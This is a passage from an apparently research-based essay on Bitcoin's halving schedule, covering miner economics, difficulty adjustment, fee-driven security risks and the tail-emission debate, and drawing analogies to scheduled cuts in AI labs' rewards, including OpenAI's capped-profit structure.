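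Bitcoin's firmness also makes its schedule hard to revise. If fees turn out to be too low to pay for security as the subsidy shrinks, users may want a permanent subsidy, which *A model for Bitcoin’s security* considers among other remedies. Nodes would automatically reject that change, just as they reject a miner's claim to an oversized reward, and its supporters would have to persuade nearly everyone to switch. This difficulty may be acceptable for a supply of coins, which mainly needs to be predictable. A timetable for AI would need revising much sooner, because its tests and thresholds could be out of date within a year or two.

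### Who can change the rule, and who wants to keep it

In all three cases, the people whose pay was at stake could gain nothing by disobeying the rule. Bitcoin's nodes discard any block that claims too large a reward. Ethereum's nodes discarded blocks that did not meet the rising difficulty. A doctor who ignored a Medicare cut would still have received the lower rate.

Most laws and promises are enforced only by punishing a breach after it happens. The offender gets the benefit first and keeps it unless a court, regulator or customer later decides to act. The problem Kydland and Prescott described can then arise, because by that time the punishment may hurt the punisher too. A government that threatened to shut down a leading AI company may not want to do so once hospitals and its own army depend on the company's models.

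Treating violations as invalid protects a rule from the people it binds, but not from those who can rewrite it. Congress could rewrite its rule by majority vote with the president's signature. Ethereum's developers needed the cooperation of node operators, who had no reason to refuse. In Bitcoin, a higher subsidy needs the agreement of the people whose holdings it would dilute. This seems the best explanation of why Bitcoin's schedule has lasted, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three cases, two of them chosen because their schedules gave way. It also explains the four halvings so far better than the fact that Bitcoin's schedule is written in software, since Ethereum's difficulty bomb was too.

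AI companies are badly placed on each of these points. A lab that writes its own safety policy can revise it without anyone's vote. A model trained in breach of a limit works just as well as a permitted one, whereas a block that nodes reject is worthless. Customers or cloud providers could reduce the lab's gain by refusing to deal with it, but it could still use the model for its own research. The general public, who have the most to gain from a strict rule, resemble the taxpayers behind the Medicare formula more than they resemble bitcoin holders. They are numerous and scattered, and no lab needs their consent to change its plans.

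## How miners respond when the reward falls

Miners cannot stop a halving, but they can decide how much computing power to run after it. Some switch their machines off, and others use them to mine a different currency or find another use for the site. Bitcoin stays close to its schedule despite these changes because the software regularly adjusts how hard it is to find a block.

### Why extra effort does not bring coins out faster

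The difficulty is the number of hashes that a miner must try, on average, to find a block. After every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time they took with the two weeks they should have taken:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ actual time)

The difficulty doubles if the last 2,016 blocks took one week and halves if they took four. No single change can exceed a factor of four in either direction. *Block Chain* mentions a small programming error that makes the software use timestamps from only 2,015 of those blocks. Every node runs this calculation, which is in Bitcoin Core's *pow.cpp*, so a miner cannot choose an easier target.

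If miners double their computing power just after a difficulty reset, blocks arrive every five minutes and the next 2,016 take one week instead of two. The difficulty then doubles, and blocks return to arriving every ten minutes. This brings the halving timetable forward by a week. From then on, the miners use twice as much computing power to earn the same number of coins, and they would have to double it again to gain another week.

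Continuous growth in computing power brings halvings forward only a little. According to *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018), the length of each difficulty period settles at two weeks divided by the factor by which computing power grows during the period. With growth of 5% per period, each one lasts 14 ÷ 1.05, or 13.3 days. An era, the 210,000 blocks between halvings, contains about 104 periods. Computing power would grow about 160-fold over an era, but the next halving would come only ten weeks early. Bitcoin's second era was shorter still because computing power grew faster.

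When miners leave, the next difficulty reset comes later. If half the computing power disappeared just after a reset, blocks would take 20 minutes each and the next reset would be four weeks away. Halvings don't coincide with resets, because the 210,000 blocks between halvings are not a multiple of the 2,016 blocks between resets. The May 2020 halving came exactly halfway between two resets, so miners had to find another 1,008 blocks before the difficulty could fall.

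### What a halving does to miners' income

Anyone with electricity and the money for machines can mine. While mining is profitable, more people join, the difficulty rises and each machine earns less. Entry stops when mining only just covers its costs. For each block, this gives the free-entry condition:

miners' spending = (subsidy + fees) × price

*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (Chen, 2025) refines this by giving miners different costs. In the model, a miner operates only if each unit of its computing power earns at least as much as it costs. The highest-cost miner still operating breaks even, and those with cheaper electricity make a profit, so total spending is somewhat lower than total income.

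The halving of April 2024 cut the subsidy from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoins a block. Fees vary a lot from block to block, but suppose they stayed at 0.2 bitcoin. A block then paid 6.45 bitcoins before the halving and 3.325 after it. If the price of bitcoin stayed the same, miners' income fell by about 48%, and under the free-entry condition their spending would eventually fall by as much. To offset the loss, the price would have to rise by about 94%. If the price didn't change, fees would have to rise to 3.325 bitcoins a block, nearly 17 times their original level.

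Spending doesn't fall by 48% overnight, because much of it is the cost of machines that miners have already bought. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) separates operating costs such as electricity, which miners pay only while they mine, from the capital cost of owning the machines, which they bear even when the machines are idle. A miner who already owns a machine will keep running it as long as it earns more than the cost of its electricity.

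A machine that earned $10 a day before the halving might earn about $5.16 after it. If it uses $4 of electricity a day, its owner keeps it on, although it now contributes much less towards its purchase price. If it uses $6, it loses money and its owner switches it off. This doesn't help the remaining miners at first, because each hash has the same chance of success until the network next adjusts the difficulty. Once 14% of the network's computing power has gone and the difficulty has adjusted, a machine earns about $6 a day, so the remaining owners of $6 machines have no more reason to leave. In this example, a 48% cut in income removes only 14% of the computing power at first. The rest of the adjustment comes later, as miners put off buying new machines.

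### Four halvings and a rising price

*Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) disputes some investors' argument that the price must double after a halving because miners produce half as many new coins. It points out that miners had already produced more than 90% of all bitcoins, so the few still to come should matter less and less to the price. The 2024 halving reduced new supply by about 450 coins a day, when people already held almost 20 million. Chen's model predicts that a halving on its own will lower the price, because less computing power makes the ledger less secure and the coins less attractive. Chen attributes past rallies to speculation at the same time, and proposes a statistical test to separate its effect from the halving's.

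*Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks* (Wang, Chu and Yang, 2019) reports miners' income around the first two halvings. Each halving happened partway through the first of the two days compared, so the table understates the full drop in income.

| Day | New coins (bitcoins) | Fees (bitcoins) | Price | Miners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2012 | 7,972 | 33.8 | $12.35 | $98,872 |
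| 29 November 2012 | 4,174 | 30.7 | $12.45 | $52,349 |
| 9 July 2016 | 3,086 | 46.6 | $649.96 | $2,036,064 |
| 10 July 2016 | 1,914 | 38.3 | $649.03 | $1,267,101 |

Neither the price nor the fees made up for the lost subsidy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither is sensitive to halvings. Two pairs of days are too few to support that conclusion. Investors knew the dates in advance, so those who expected an effect could have traded on it months earlier. Fortune's *Bitcoin's halving will be over in a flash* (2024) describes price moves of close to 20% and 40% shortly before the 2016 and 2020 halvings. In 2024, the price instead fell by 12% in the two weeks before the halving (Fortune, 2024).

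Computing power has not collapsed after a halving either, despite several warnings. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) predicted that miners might abandon Bitcoin almost overnight in 2016 if other currencies paid better. Wang and colleagues found that Bitcoin's hash rate grew by about 0.4% a day from February 2016 to November 2018, doubling roughly every six months. The other currencies were probably too small to absorb Bitcoin's miners.

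*Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (2021) reports that the hash rate fell significantly after the halving on 11 May 2020, while the price stayed about the same. A week later the hash rate rose significantly again, also without a matching rise in price. The free-entry condition alone does not explain this. Seasonal moves within China may partly explain it. Fortune's *Where will Bitcoin go after the halvening* (2020) describes miners moving their machines from dry northern regions to provinces such as Yunnan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power is plentiful. The machines could not mine in transit, and they may have come back on with cheaper electricity. The difficulty reset due a little over a week after the halving could also have drawn some miners back.

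Three weeks before that halving, Lasi and Saul (2020), in *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin*, suggested that the hash rate might be close to its peak if the price and fees stayed roughly where they were. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) instead describes an extreme surge in the price in the second half of 2020, which the hash rate had not yet matched. The forecast failed, but this doesn't show that its reasoning was wrong, because the price and fees did not stay roughly the same.

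*Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (Lee, 2026) examined 50,000 blocks on either side of the 2024 halving and found that both miners' rewards and demand for transactions declined substantially. Miners therefore could not count on fees to replace the subsidy. Over the longer run, however, they did not leave in large numbers. *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026) reports a hash rate of about 43 exahashes (billion billion hashes) per second in January 2019 and about 1,000 in February 2026, a roughly 23-fold increase over a period when the subsidy fell by three quarters.

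The growth in the hash rate is weak evidence that miners can cope with a shrinking reward, because the reward was usually growing in dollars. On the day after the second halving, miners earned fewer than half as many bitcoins as on the day after the first, but 24 times as many dollars. Newer machines also compute more hashes for the same electricity, so the hash rate can rise even when miners spend less. With only four halvings, each in a different market, nobody can reliably separate the effect of the schedule from these trends. Market growth could similarly offset a planned cut in the profits from AI. If the market for AI models doubled while a rule halved the leader's share of the profit, the leader would have as much to gain as before.

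### What miners did when their income really fell

Miners' income per unit of computing power fell much further in 2018 than it does at a halving, because the price of bitcoin dropped while more machines joined the network. Wang and colleagues calculate that this income fell by more than 96% between December 2017 and November 2018 for AntPool, one of the largest pools. AntPool's hash rate kept growing for almost all of that period. The large pools began to cut back only at the end, and a month later income per unit had risen by about half from its lowest level.

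Wang and colleagues explain this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing harder whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. Two pools of equal size each get half the reward. If one expands by 20%, its share rises to about 55%. If both expand by 20%, each still gets half, so neither gets any extra reward from the machines it bought.

The explanation is plausible, but the model behind it leaves out the cost of extra machines. It includes only each pool's share of the reward, so expanding always looks worthwhile, however small the reward becomes. In practice, expanding stops being worthwhile at some point, which miners seem to have reached in November 2018. Some of the earlier growth may also have come from machines that miners ordered when prices were high and installed after prices fell. AI companies likewise commit to data centres years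 ahead, so even a cut that changed their plans might take a long time to slow them down.

### Bitcoin Cash cuts its reward first

Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, kept the halving schedule and the type of hash that miners compute, so the same machines can mine either currency. Their owners can switch at almost no cost. Bitcoin Cash reached its halving on 8 April 2020, about a month before Bitcoin. CryptoSlate attributes the earlier date to problems with Bitcoin Cash's difficulty rule in 2017. During that month, miners could compare Bitcoin Cash's halved reward with the unchanged reward of Bitcoin, the larger currency.

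In theory, miners divide their computing power between two currencies in proportion to the rewards. *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (Bissias, Böhme and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a miner with six hashes a second and two currencies that are identical except that one coin is worth twice as much as the other. The miner does best by putting four hashes on the more valuable currency and two on the other. Putting all six on the first would raise its difficulty so much that the second would become more profitable to mine.

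Bitcoin Cash miners earned almost all their income from the block subsidy. The Block's *Bitcoin Cash hash rate drops following block reward halving* (2020) puts their subsidy income for March at $13.34 million and their fees at less than $4,200. The halving therefore cut their income by almost exactly half. The hash rate fell from above 4 exahashes per second to around 1.9 by the end of the day of the halving, and reached as low as 0.42 the next day.

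Far more than half the miners left at first because the difficulty had not yet adjusted. Until it did, a machine earned about half as much on Bitcoin Cash as on Bitcoin, so miners interested only in profit had reason to leave. 21Shares' *Bitcoin Cash Halving Impact & Market Trends Explained* (2020) reports 149 blocks on 8 April and 55 on 9 April, an average of 26.2 minutes per block on the second day. Production of new coins fell by 72% that day, although the scheduled cut was only half.

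Bitcoin Cash recovered within days because it recalculated its difficulty after every block. *Unstable Throughput* (2020) explains that the rule used the work done over roughly the previous 144 blocks, normally about a day's worth. It brought the average time between blocks back to ten minutes, but blocks then came in bursts. K33's *The aftermath of the BCH and BSV halvings* (2020) found that most hours had two or three blocks, followed each day by a seven-hour stretch when the rate sometimes reached 30 an hour. K33 suspected that large miners were switching back and forth to mine when difficulty was low. Bitcoin's own rule would have taken much longer to respond to a similar loss.

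After a week, the results were close to what theory predicted. Bitcoin SV, a smaller currency that had split from Bitcoin Cash, halved its reward soon after Bitcoin Cash did. With both rewards halved and prices unchanged, Bitcoin Cash's share of the three currencies' computing power should have fallen from 3.4% to about 1.75%, and Bitcoin SV's from 2.39% to about 1.23%. K33 measured 1.5% and 1.19%. Bitcoin Cash's price fell further than Bitcoin's that week, which may account for some of the difference.

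Bissias and colleagues tested the same prediction on hourly data from January 2018 through July 2020, which includes both currencies' halvings. The typical error in 2020 was about a quarter of a percentage point, which is small overall but large enough to matter for a currency with a share of only 2% or 3%. They also show that a miner who stays with one currency out of loyalty makes no lasting difference, because other miners move the opposite way until the split matches the rewards again.

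Most of the computing power that left the two smaller currencies probably went to Bitcoin. K33 estimated that this migration added about 3 exahashes per second, while Bitcoin's total grew by about 15, so Bitcoin was gaining miners for other reasons too. When Bitcoin halved in May, its miners had no comparable alternative. K33 had calculated that even if the two smaller currencies doubled their computing power, Bitcoin would lose only 3% of its own.

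The order of the cuts mattered as much as their size. When one small currency cut its reward by 50%, more than half of its miners went elsewhere within a day, while a cut of the same size that reached nearly all miners caused a brief dip in mining. If one country capped the profits of its AI companies, some of the money, chips and researchers would probably go to companies elsewhere. They would move more slowly than miners did, because mining machines can switch currencies without being physically moved.

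### Leaving mining for AI

Bitcoin miners can now switch to serving AI companies, an option they lacked in 2020. AI companies need buildings with large electricity connections, which mining companies already own. Mining chips are useless for AI because they can compute only one kind of hash, so a mining company that switches keeps its site and replaces its computers.

Core Scientific, a large American mining company, agreed in June 2024 to host AI computers for the cloud company CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. In November 2025, IREN, another miner, announced a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion. The same month, Bitfarms said it would wind down bitcoin mining over the next two years and turn to AI computing.

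Core Scientific's deal came about six weeks after the fourth halving. The three earlier halvings cut the subsidy by the same proportion without sending miners into AI, but by 2024 demand for AI computing had grown. The halving probably made some owners more willing to accept an offer, and the size of the offers explains why they chose AI over closing or waiting for bitcoin's price to recover.

The two causes should also affect the remaining miners differently. A halving reduces what every machine earns, and the most expensive to run shut down until the rest can cover their costs. Those that remain still earn less than before, unless the bitcoin price or fees have risen. When AI companies take over mining sites, the subsidy stays the same and fewer machines share it, so the remaining miners earn more once the difficulty has adjusted. A falling hash rate and rising income per machine, at a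 steady bitcoin price, would suggest that AI demand was the cause.

Despite these conversions, the network's hash rate was still about 1,000 exahashes per second in February 2026, though we can't determine from that figure how much larger the network would have been without them. Other miners can replace those who leave if they can still find cheap electricity, but AI companies are now bidding for the same supply. Miners who left Bitcoin Cash in April 2020 could return the same afternoon, but a mining company that has signed a 12-year hosting contract can't easily return when the price of bitcoin rises.

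## Whether honest mining survives as the subsidy disappears

Bitcoin's halvings are meant to limit the supply of coins, but they also reduce what miners are paid for keeping the ledger safe. A rising coin price has mostly offset these cuts so far, but it can't do so once the subsidy reaches zero. Fees alone must then cover the security budget, which is everything miners receive for adding blocks.

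A smaller budget for paying miners makes it cheaper for an attacker to outspend the honest ones. The switch to fees also makes some blocks worth far more than others, which could tempt ordinary miners to cheat one another.

### How much value a reward can protect

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) starts from two conditions. The first is free entry, under which miners make no profit, so their spending on each block equals the reward for it. The second is that an attack must cost more than the attacker can gain.

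The attack is the double spend that Nakamoto feared, in which a miner with most of the computing power takes back its own payments. In Budish's main example, the attacker spends an hour making such payments, and the recipients wait an hour before handing anything over. The cheapest attack then needs about 1.43 times the computing power of all the honest miners, for an average of 14 blocks. Honest miners spend one block's reward on each block, so the attacker spends 1.43 × 14, or about 20 rewards. Putting the two conditions together gives:

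reward per block > attacker's gain ÷ 20

Budish puts miners' recent income at about $250,000 a block. At that income, an attack is profitable only if it can steal more than $5 million. If the reward halves and nothing else changes, some miners leave, the attacker needs less computing power, and the break-even theft falls to $2.5 million. The table applies Budish's estimates to three rewards. The times in it cover both the attacker's payments and the recipients' wait.

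| Reward per block | Largest theft deterred, 2 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $5 million | $44 million | $275 million |
| $125,000 | $2.5 million | $22 million | $137 million |
| $25,000 | $0.5 million | $4.4 million | $27 million |

Deterring a theft of $1 billion in the two-hour case would take a reward of $50 million a block, or $2.6 trillion a year. Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that relies entirely on the guards at its door. An ordinary bank can also call the police, who protect many banks at once, and the threat of prison deters robbers without anyone having to carry it out.

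Even the factor of 20 may be generous to Bitcoin. A successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the replacement chain. If the price of bitcoin doesn't fall and the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, those rewards repay the whole cost of the attack.

Bitcoin has nevertheless not suffered a successful attack of this kind, which Budish attributes to its specialised mining machines. Their chips can only mine bitcoin, so they would lose most of their value if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish estimates that the network's machines are worth about $12.5 billion, and an outside attacker would need at least as many machines. The equipment at risk would be worth about 2,500 times what it costs to run for a few hours.

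This defence also weakens with each halving, because a machine is worth only what it can earn, so half the reward will eventually support half the value of machines. It also works only if an attack makes bitcoin's price collapse, and some people would profit from a collapse. Budish found about $24 billion in outstanding bitcoin futures on cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024. Someone who had used such contracts to bet against bitcoin might accept the loss of their machines' value.

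### When one block is worth more than the next

The subsidy is also useful because it pays the same for every block between halvings. Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) asked in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* what miners would do if they earned only fees. Fees build up as users send transactions, so a block that takes half an hour to find collects far more than one that takes a minute.

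Suppose the latest block took 100 bitcoins in fees and only 5 have arrived since. An honest miner builds on that block and earns 5. A dishonest miner can instead build on the previous block and try to replace the latest one, with 105 bitcoins in fees to choose from. It takes 55 and leaves 50 for the next miner to collect by building on its block. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting.

The network now has two chains of equal length, and the next miner decides which one survives. Bitcoin's software favours the block it received first by default, but a miner can change this without breaking any rule that nodes check. Building on the original block pays 5 bitcoins plus any new fees, while building on the replacement pays 50 plus the same fees. A miner who cares only about income chooses the replacement, and the miner of the original block loses all the income from it.

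Undercutting fails if every other miner sticks to the default. But in the model it is profitable as long as the miners who stick to the default hold no more than two-thirds of the computing power and the rest build on whichever competing block leaves them more fees. Miners then have to leave fees unclaimed to protect their own blocks, and in simulations of many small miners they left more and more. The model also has a stable outcome, in which every miner deliberately leaves some transactions out and the queue of unprocessed payments keeps growing.

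Miners have other ways to cheat. A block found seconds after the last one contains almost no fees, so its finder loses little by keeping it secret and trying to build a private lead, a strategy called selfish mining. Some miners might switch off their machines until enough fees have arrived to cover the electricity. These practices weaken the ledger, because computing power that is idle or spent on discarded blocks doesn't protect it from attackers. A majority attack could then succeed with much less than half of the network's total computing power.

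The model assumes that fees arrive at a steady rate, that news travels instantly and that a block has room for every waiting transaction. The last assumption matters most. When blocks are full, the transactions left in the queue are worth nearly as much as those just processed, so the next miner has less reason to try to replace the last block. In July 2016, Carlsten and colleagues found that 702 of the 1,000 most recent blocks were full. Fees in the full blocks averaged 0.49 bitcoin but varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.25. CITP's *Bitcoin is unstable without the block reward* (2016), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that a limit on block size reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

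Later work has dropped the assumption of unlimited block space. In *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards*, Sarenche, Nikova and colleagues (2024) built one model in which blocks that take longer to mine carry higher fees, as in real data, and another that simulates the queue of waiting transactions from historical records. In the simpler model, as the subsidy approaches zero, a miner with 16% of the computing power, a share some mining pools already have, can profit by deviating from the honest strategy. This result assumes that when two blocks compete, half of the honest miners hear of the deviating miner's block first.

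Sarenche and colleagues also found that volatile fees shrink or eliminate the initial loss from selfish mining, so it could be profitable at once. With a fixed reward, a selfish miner loses money for at least two weeks, until the difficulty falls, which gives other miners time to notice.

These models measure a miner's gains in bitcoins, so they leave out what the miner would lose if visible cheating drove down the price. A large pool might avoid cheating for that reason, and also because its members could take their machines elsewhere. But undercutting requires no majority of mining power and no outright theft from users, so it might alarm the market less than a double spend would.

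### A threshold for cheating

In Lee's model, each miner decides at every block whether to mine honestly or deviate, knowing the fees on offer, any private gains, its own share of the computing power and how fast blocks travel. Miners value future income almost as highly as present income, but the choice at one block doesn't change the options at the next, so a miner can compare the payoffs from honest mining and deviating one block at a time.

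Deviating in this model means holding back a finished block for *w* seconds in order to earn an extra gain *G*. The delay gives someone else time to publish a competing block, and it multiplies the chance that the miner's own block survives by *e*^(−*w*/600), since blocks arrive every 600 seconds on average. If *X* is the normal reward, including fees, deviating pays when:

*G* ≥ (*e*^(*w*/600) − 1) × *X*

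With a delay of one second, a miner would deviate from honest mining for an extra gain of about 0.17% of the reward. That is about $420 when the reward is $250,000, but only about $8 when there is no subsidy and the reward is $5,000 in fees.

Lee presents 0.17% as the threshold in a world without a subsidy, but the percentage depends only on the assumed one-second delay, so it is the same today. A ten-second delay would raise it to 1.7%. The subsidy changes the reward that the percentage applies to. If the reward shrinks while opportunities for private gain stay as large as they are now, more of those opportunities will be worth taking.

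Lee looked for signs of this around the 2024 halving, using a score that compares what a miner earned from a block with what it could have earned from publicly visible transactions. A low score suggests that the miner had a private reason for its choices. The share of low-scoring blocks did not rise persistently after the halving, and it jumped only briefly, when the fee market was disturbed. This is mildly reassuring, but the score is based on a block's contents, so it would not reveal a miner who published a block late. Profits recovered mainly at the largest pools, which suggests a different danger, that smaller miners could leave and a few companies could end up in control.

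Lee then reran the same blocks without a subsidy, assuming that miners who deviate gain an extra 0.17% of the reward. They deviated in more than 70% of blocks, above the 50% that Lee treats as the limit for a stable network. The result is fragile because the assumed gain is almost exactly at the break-even point, where small changes can switch many blocks between honest mining and deviation.

The paper tests three remedies. A base fee would rise when blocks are more than 80% full and fall when they are emptier. A fee floor would set a minimum income from fees. An adaptive size limit would let blocks grow from one to two megabytes when demand is high and shrink when it is low. Every combination that included the base fee kept deviation below 50%, and the base fee with the floor worked best. Without the base fee, the other two remedies came close to 50%.

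The floor works partly because miners in the model receive the minimum even when users pay less, whereas real users could respond by sending fewer transactions. Lee's results also compare only today's subsidy with no subsidy, so they don't show when problems would arise as the subsidy shrinks. When Lee summarised the paper on the developers' mailing list in July 2026, Melvin Carvalho asked whether deviation might become significant by about 2040 or only much later, but nobody in the archived discussion answered.

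### Reasons to expect less trouble

In June 2026, *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* (show1225, 2026) proposed a permanent subsidy and started a long argument on the technical forum Delving Bitcoin about whether there was a problem to solve.

Nakamoto expected transaction fees to replace the subsidy. Bitcoin processed about 4,334 transactions per block from April to June 2026, and in April the subsidy was worth about $213,000 a block. Replacing it would take about $49 more in fees per transaction, which many users would not pay. The proposal estimated that raising fees to about 40 satoshis per byte would drive away three-quarters of transactions and bring in 0.167 bitcoin a block, roughly a twentieth of the subsidy. The number of lost transactions is a guess, and most of them would be transfers of tokens called Runes, for which demand could vanish anyway. *Surprisingly, Tail Emission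 Is Not Inflationary* (Todd, 2022) also reports that fees had never consistently exceeded 5% to 10% of miners' pay in any notable proof-of-work currency, except in Ethereum from June 2020 to August 2021.

The developer Anthony Towns argued that the subsidy is still growing in dollars, and that miners will try harder to earn fees once it stops growing. The monthly figures he posted support the first claim up to 2024, since the subsidy reached a new dollar high in every era. Since the last halving, it has peaked at about $371,000 a block, below the $436,000 it reached just before that halving. The current era has two years left, so the subsidy may still set a new high. But for it to be worth as much after the 2040 halving as it was in April 2026, the price of bitcoin would have to rise 16-fold, to more than $1 million a coin.

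A higher bitcoin price would also increase the value of what an attacker could steal. Miners now receive new coins equal to about 0.8% of the total supply each year, and by 2040 they will receive about 0.05%, regardless of the price. If the value of potential thefts rises in proportion to the price, the protection funded by the subsidy will still shrink relative to that value.

Large holders could mine at a loss to protect the value of their coins. A company with billions of dollars in bitcoin might well spend millions on this in an emergency, but a permanent arrangement would have a free-rider problem. Someone who owns 1% of all bitcoins would pay the full cost of their extra mining and receive 1% of the benefit, so each holder would prefer to leave it to the others. The arrangement would also give a few rich owners control of the ledger, which Bitcoin was supposed to avoid.

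In the most persuasive reply, Maxwell pointed out that users can choose their level of security by waiting for more blocks before they accept a payment. Budish's figures support this. With a reward of $25,000 and a wait of almost a day, Bitcoin could deter a theft of $4.4 million, nearly as much as a reward of $250,000 deters with a wait of an hour. A person selling a house could easily wait a day, but an exchange whose customers trade by the minute would find it harder. Waiting also doesn't help against an attacker who wants to crash the price.

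Maxwell also thinks Bitcoin may be paying for far more security than it needs, since other currencies survive on much less. Towns put miners' income on Bitcoin Cash at about $745 a block. But much less money moves on Bitcoin Cash, so an attacker would also gain less.

Another participant, micah541, doubted that anyone would attack even if the subsidy fell to a tenth of its present level overnight. In that case, users could temporarily accept blocks only from a list of approved miners. This might save the currency, and the prospect of it might deter an attacker, but Bitcoin's security would then depend on trusting particular people. micah541 was more worried about gradual mergers that leave a handful of miners in charge, which higher pay might not prevent.

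### A subsidy that never ends

Carlsten and colleagues suggested that designers of new currencies should make the block reward permanent and accept the inflation. Monero, a currency designed for private payments, has a permanent reward. A reader's comment under the CITP article gives Monero's minimum reward as 0.3 monero a minute, or about 158,000 coins a year.

Todd argues that such a reward doesn't cause lasting inflation, because people keep losing the passwords to their coins. The more coins there are, the more people lose each year, until losses match new issuance. The usable supply therefore settles at the yearly issuance divided by the yearly rate of loss. If Monero's owners lost 1% of their coins each year, its usable supply would settle at about 15.8 million coins.

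A permanent subsidy guarantees that miners will keep receiving new coins, but it doesn't guarantee a level of security. *Danube Upgrade Brings the Evolution of Tail Emission Economics to Alephium*, an article promoting a rival currency, notes that Monero's fixed reward might no longer pay miners enough if the coin's price fell a long way. Higher fees would then have to make up the difference, as in Bitcoin.

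The 2026 proposal would fix Bitcoin's subsidy permanently at 0.25 bitcoin a block from block 1,680,000, in about 2040, when the halving would otherwise cut it to about 0.195. Miners would create 13,140 coins a year, about 0.06% of the supply. The software would also destroy part of users' fees, so the total supply could fall in busy years and might pass 21 million in quiet ones. Christine Kim, who writes a newsletter on blockchain development, identifies the proposal's author only by the pseudonym show1225.

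Show1225's main argument is that once the subsidy ends, only people who make transactions will pay for mining. People who hold bitcoin for years without spending it benefit from the miners' work as much as anyone, but pay no fees. For now they pay indirectly, because the subsidy dilutes their coins.

The figure of 0.25 is a tentative margin of safety. At April 2026 prices it comes to about $17,000 a block, which by Budish's main estimate would deter a double spend of up to $340,000. Show1225 concedes that nobody knows the right amount and describes the halvings as a game of chicken that gradually reveals the minimum. But the subsidy keeps falling whether or not the ledger is still safe, and the clearest sign that it had fallen too far would be a successful attack.

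Wuille called the proposal "a complete non-starter" for Bitcoin, but did not think permanent inflation was necessarily a bad idea and would like to see it tried in a competing currency. Users joined Bitcoin on the understanding that its supply was finite, and Wuille thinks its main strength is their confidence that nobody can change such things. Maxwell agreed and added that new coins enrich whoever receives them at everyone else's expense. Towns thought the makers of mining chips would be the eventual winners, since higher pay attracts more miners, who all need machines.

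Lopp pointed out that Bitcoin's software has no access to the price of a bitcoin, so it cannot aim for a given level of security in dollars. He preferred to shrink the maximum block size when demand is weak, which would make users compete for space and push fees up. This change could be made through a soft fork, and show1225 accepted that it was more realistic to try first. According to Spark's *tail emission*, nobody had submitted a formal Bitcoin Improvement Proposal for a permanent subsidy as of 2026.

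Holders can block a direct increase in the subsidy by doing nothing, but one participant in the discussion described a way around them. A soft fork could permanently freeze half of every balance every four years. The block subsidy and the spendable supply would then halve together, so the subsidy would stay the same size relative to the supply. Old nodes would accept the new chain, because freezing coins only tightens the rules. If most miners backed such a change, holders who objected would have to organise and install new software to stop it.

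## Which rewards in AI development could be cut on a schedule

Bitcoin's software can halve miners' pay because it creates that pay. AI labs get their money from customers and investors, so a scheduled cut would need a tax, a contract or a company charter.

### Three rewards and who pays them

The prize is the extra commercial value a lab gains by leading the market. It comes from customers who choose the leading model over its rivals, and arriving early helps a lab win it. A smaller prize should therefore weaken the motive to race. A single lab can't shrink the prize by charging less or refusing business, because a competitor would collect it instead. A government could shrink it for every lab, for example with a tax on the leader's profits that rises every few years.

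Investors' returns come out of the same profits, but the company pays them on terms agreed with each investor. Limiting these returns leaves market leadership as valuable as before, but changes who receives the money and perhaps how much risk investors want the company to take. Suppose they must choose between a plan that will certainly return 50 times their money and one with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a limit, the risky plan returns 100 times their money on average, so they prefer it. With a limit of 100 times, it returns only ten times on average, so they prefer the safe one. But a low limit may drive investors to a lab that has none.

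Payments for safety work include grants from charities and governments, and bounties that labs pay to outsiders who find dangerous flaws in their models. Like Bitcoin's subsidy, these payments reward conduct that protects other people, so cutting them should produce less of it. This cut is the most likely to do harm, but it would also be the easiest to make, since a funder can write smaller amounts into each new contract without a new law or an agreement among rivals.

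### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The announcement, *OpenAI LP* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2019), named Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among the investors and called them "mission-aligned". The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $1 million investment could return no more than $100 million (Fortune, 2024). Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

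OpenAI's profit cap somewhat resembled Bitcoin's falling reward, because OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at a lower multiple of their investment. People who came early took the most risk and could earn the most. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was already in single digits.

Unlike Bitcoin's subsidy, the cap had no fixed schedule. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor, and the terms later loosened. According to press reports from 2023, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* says OpenAI has not acknowledged these reports. At 20% a year, the cap would double in 3.8 years, roughly the time Bitcoin's subsidy takes to halve.

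In May 2025 OpenAI announced a plan that would remove the cap. Altman told reporters that demand for AI tools was much greater than expected, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate the development of advanced AI. Investors also had a strong bargaining position because they could reportedly demand back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not end its nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

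OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit remained formally in control. The nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the caps. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), it now has ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion when the change was completed, and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now benefit proportionally when the company's value rises.

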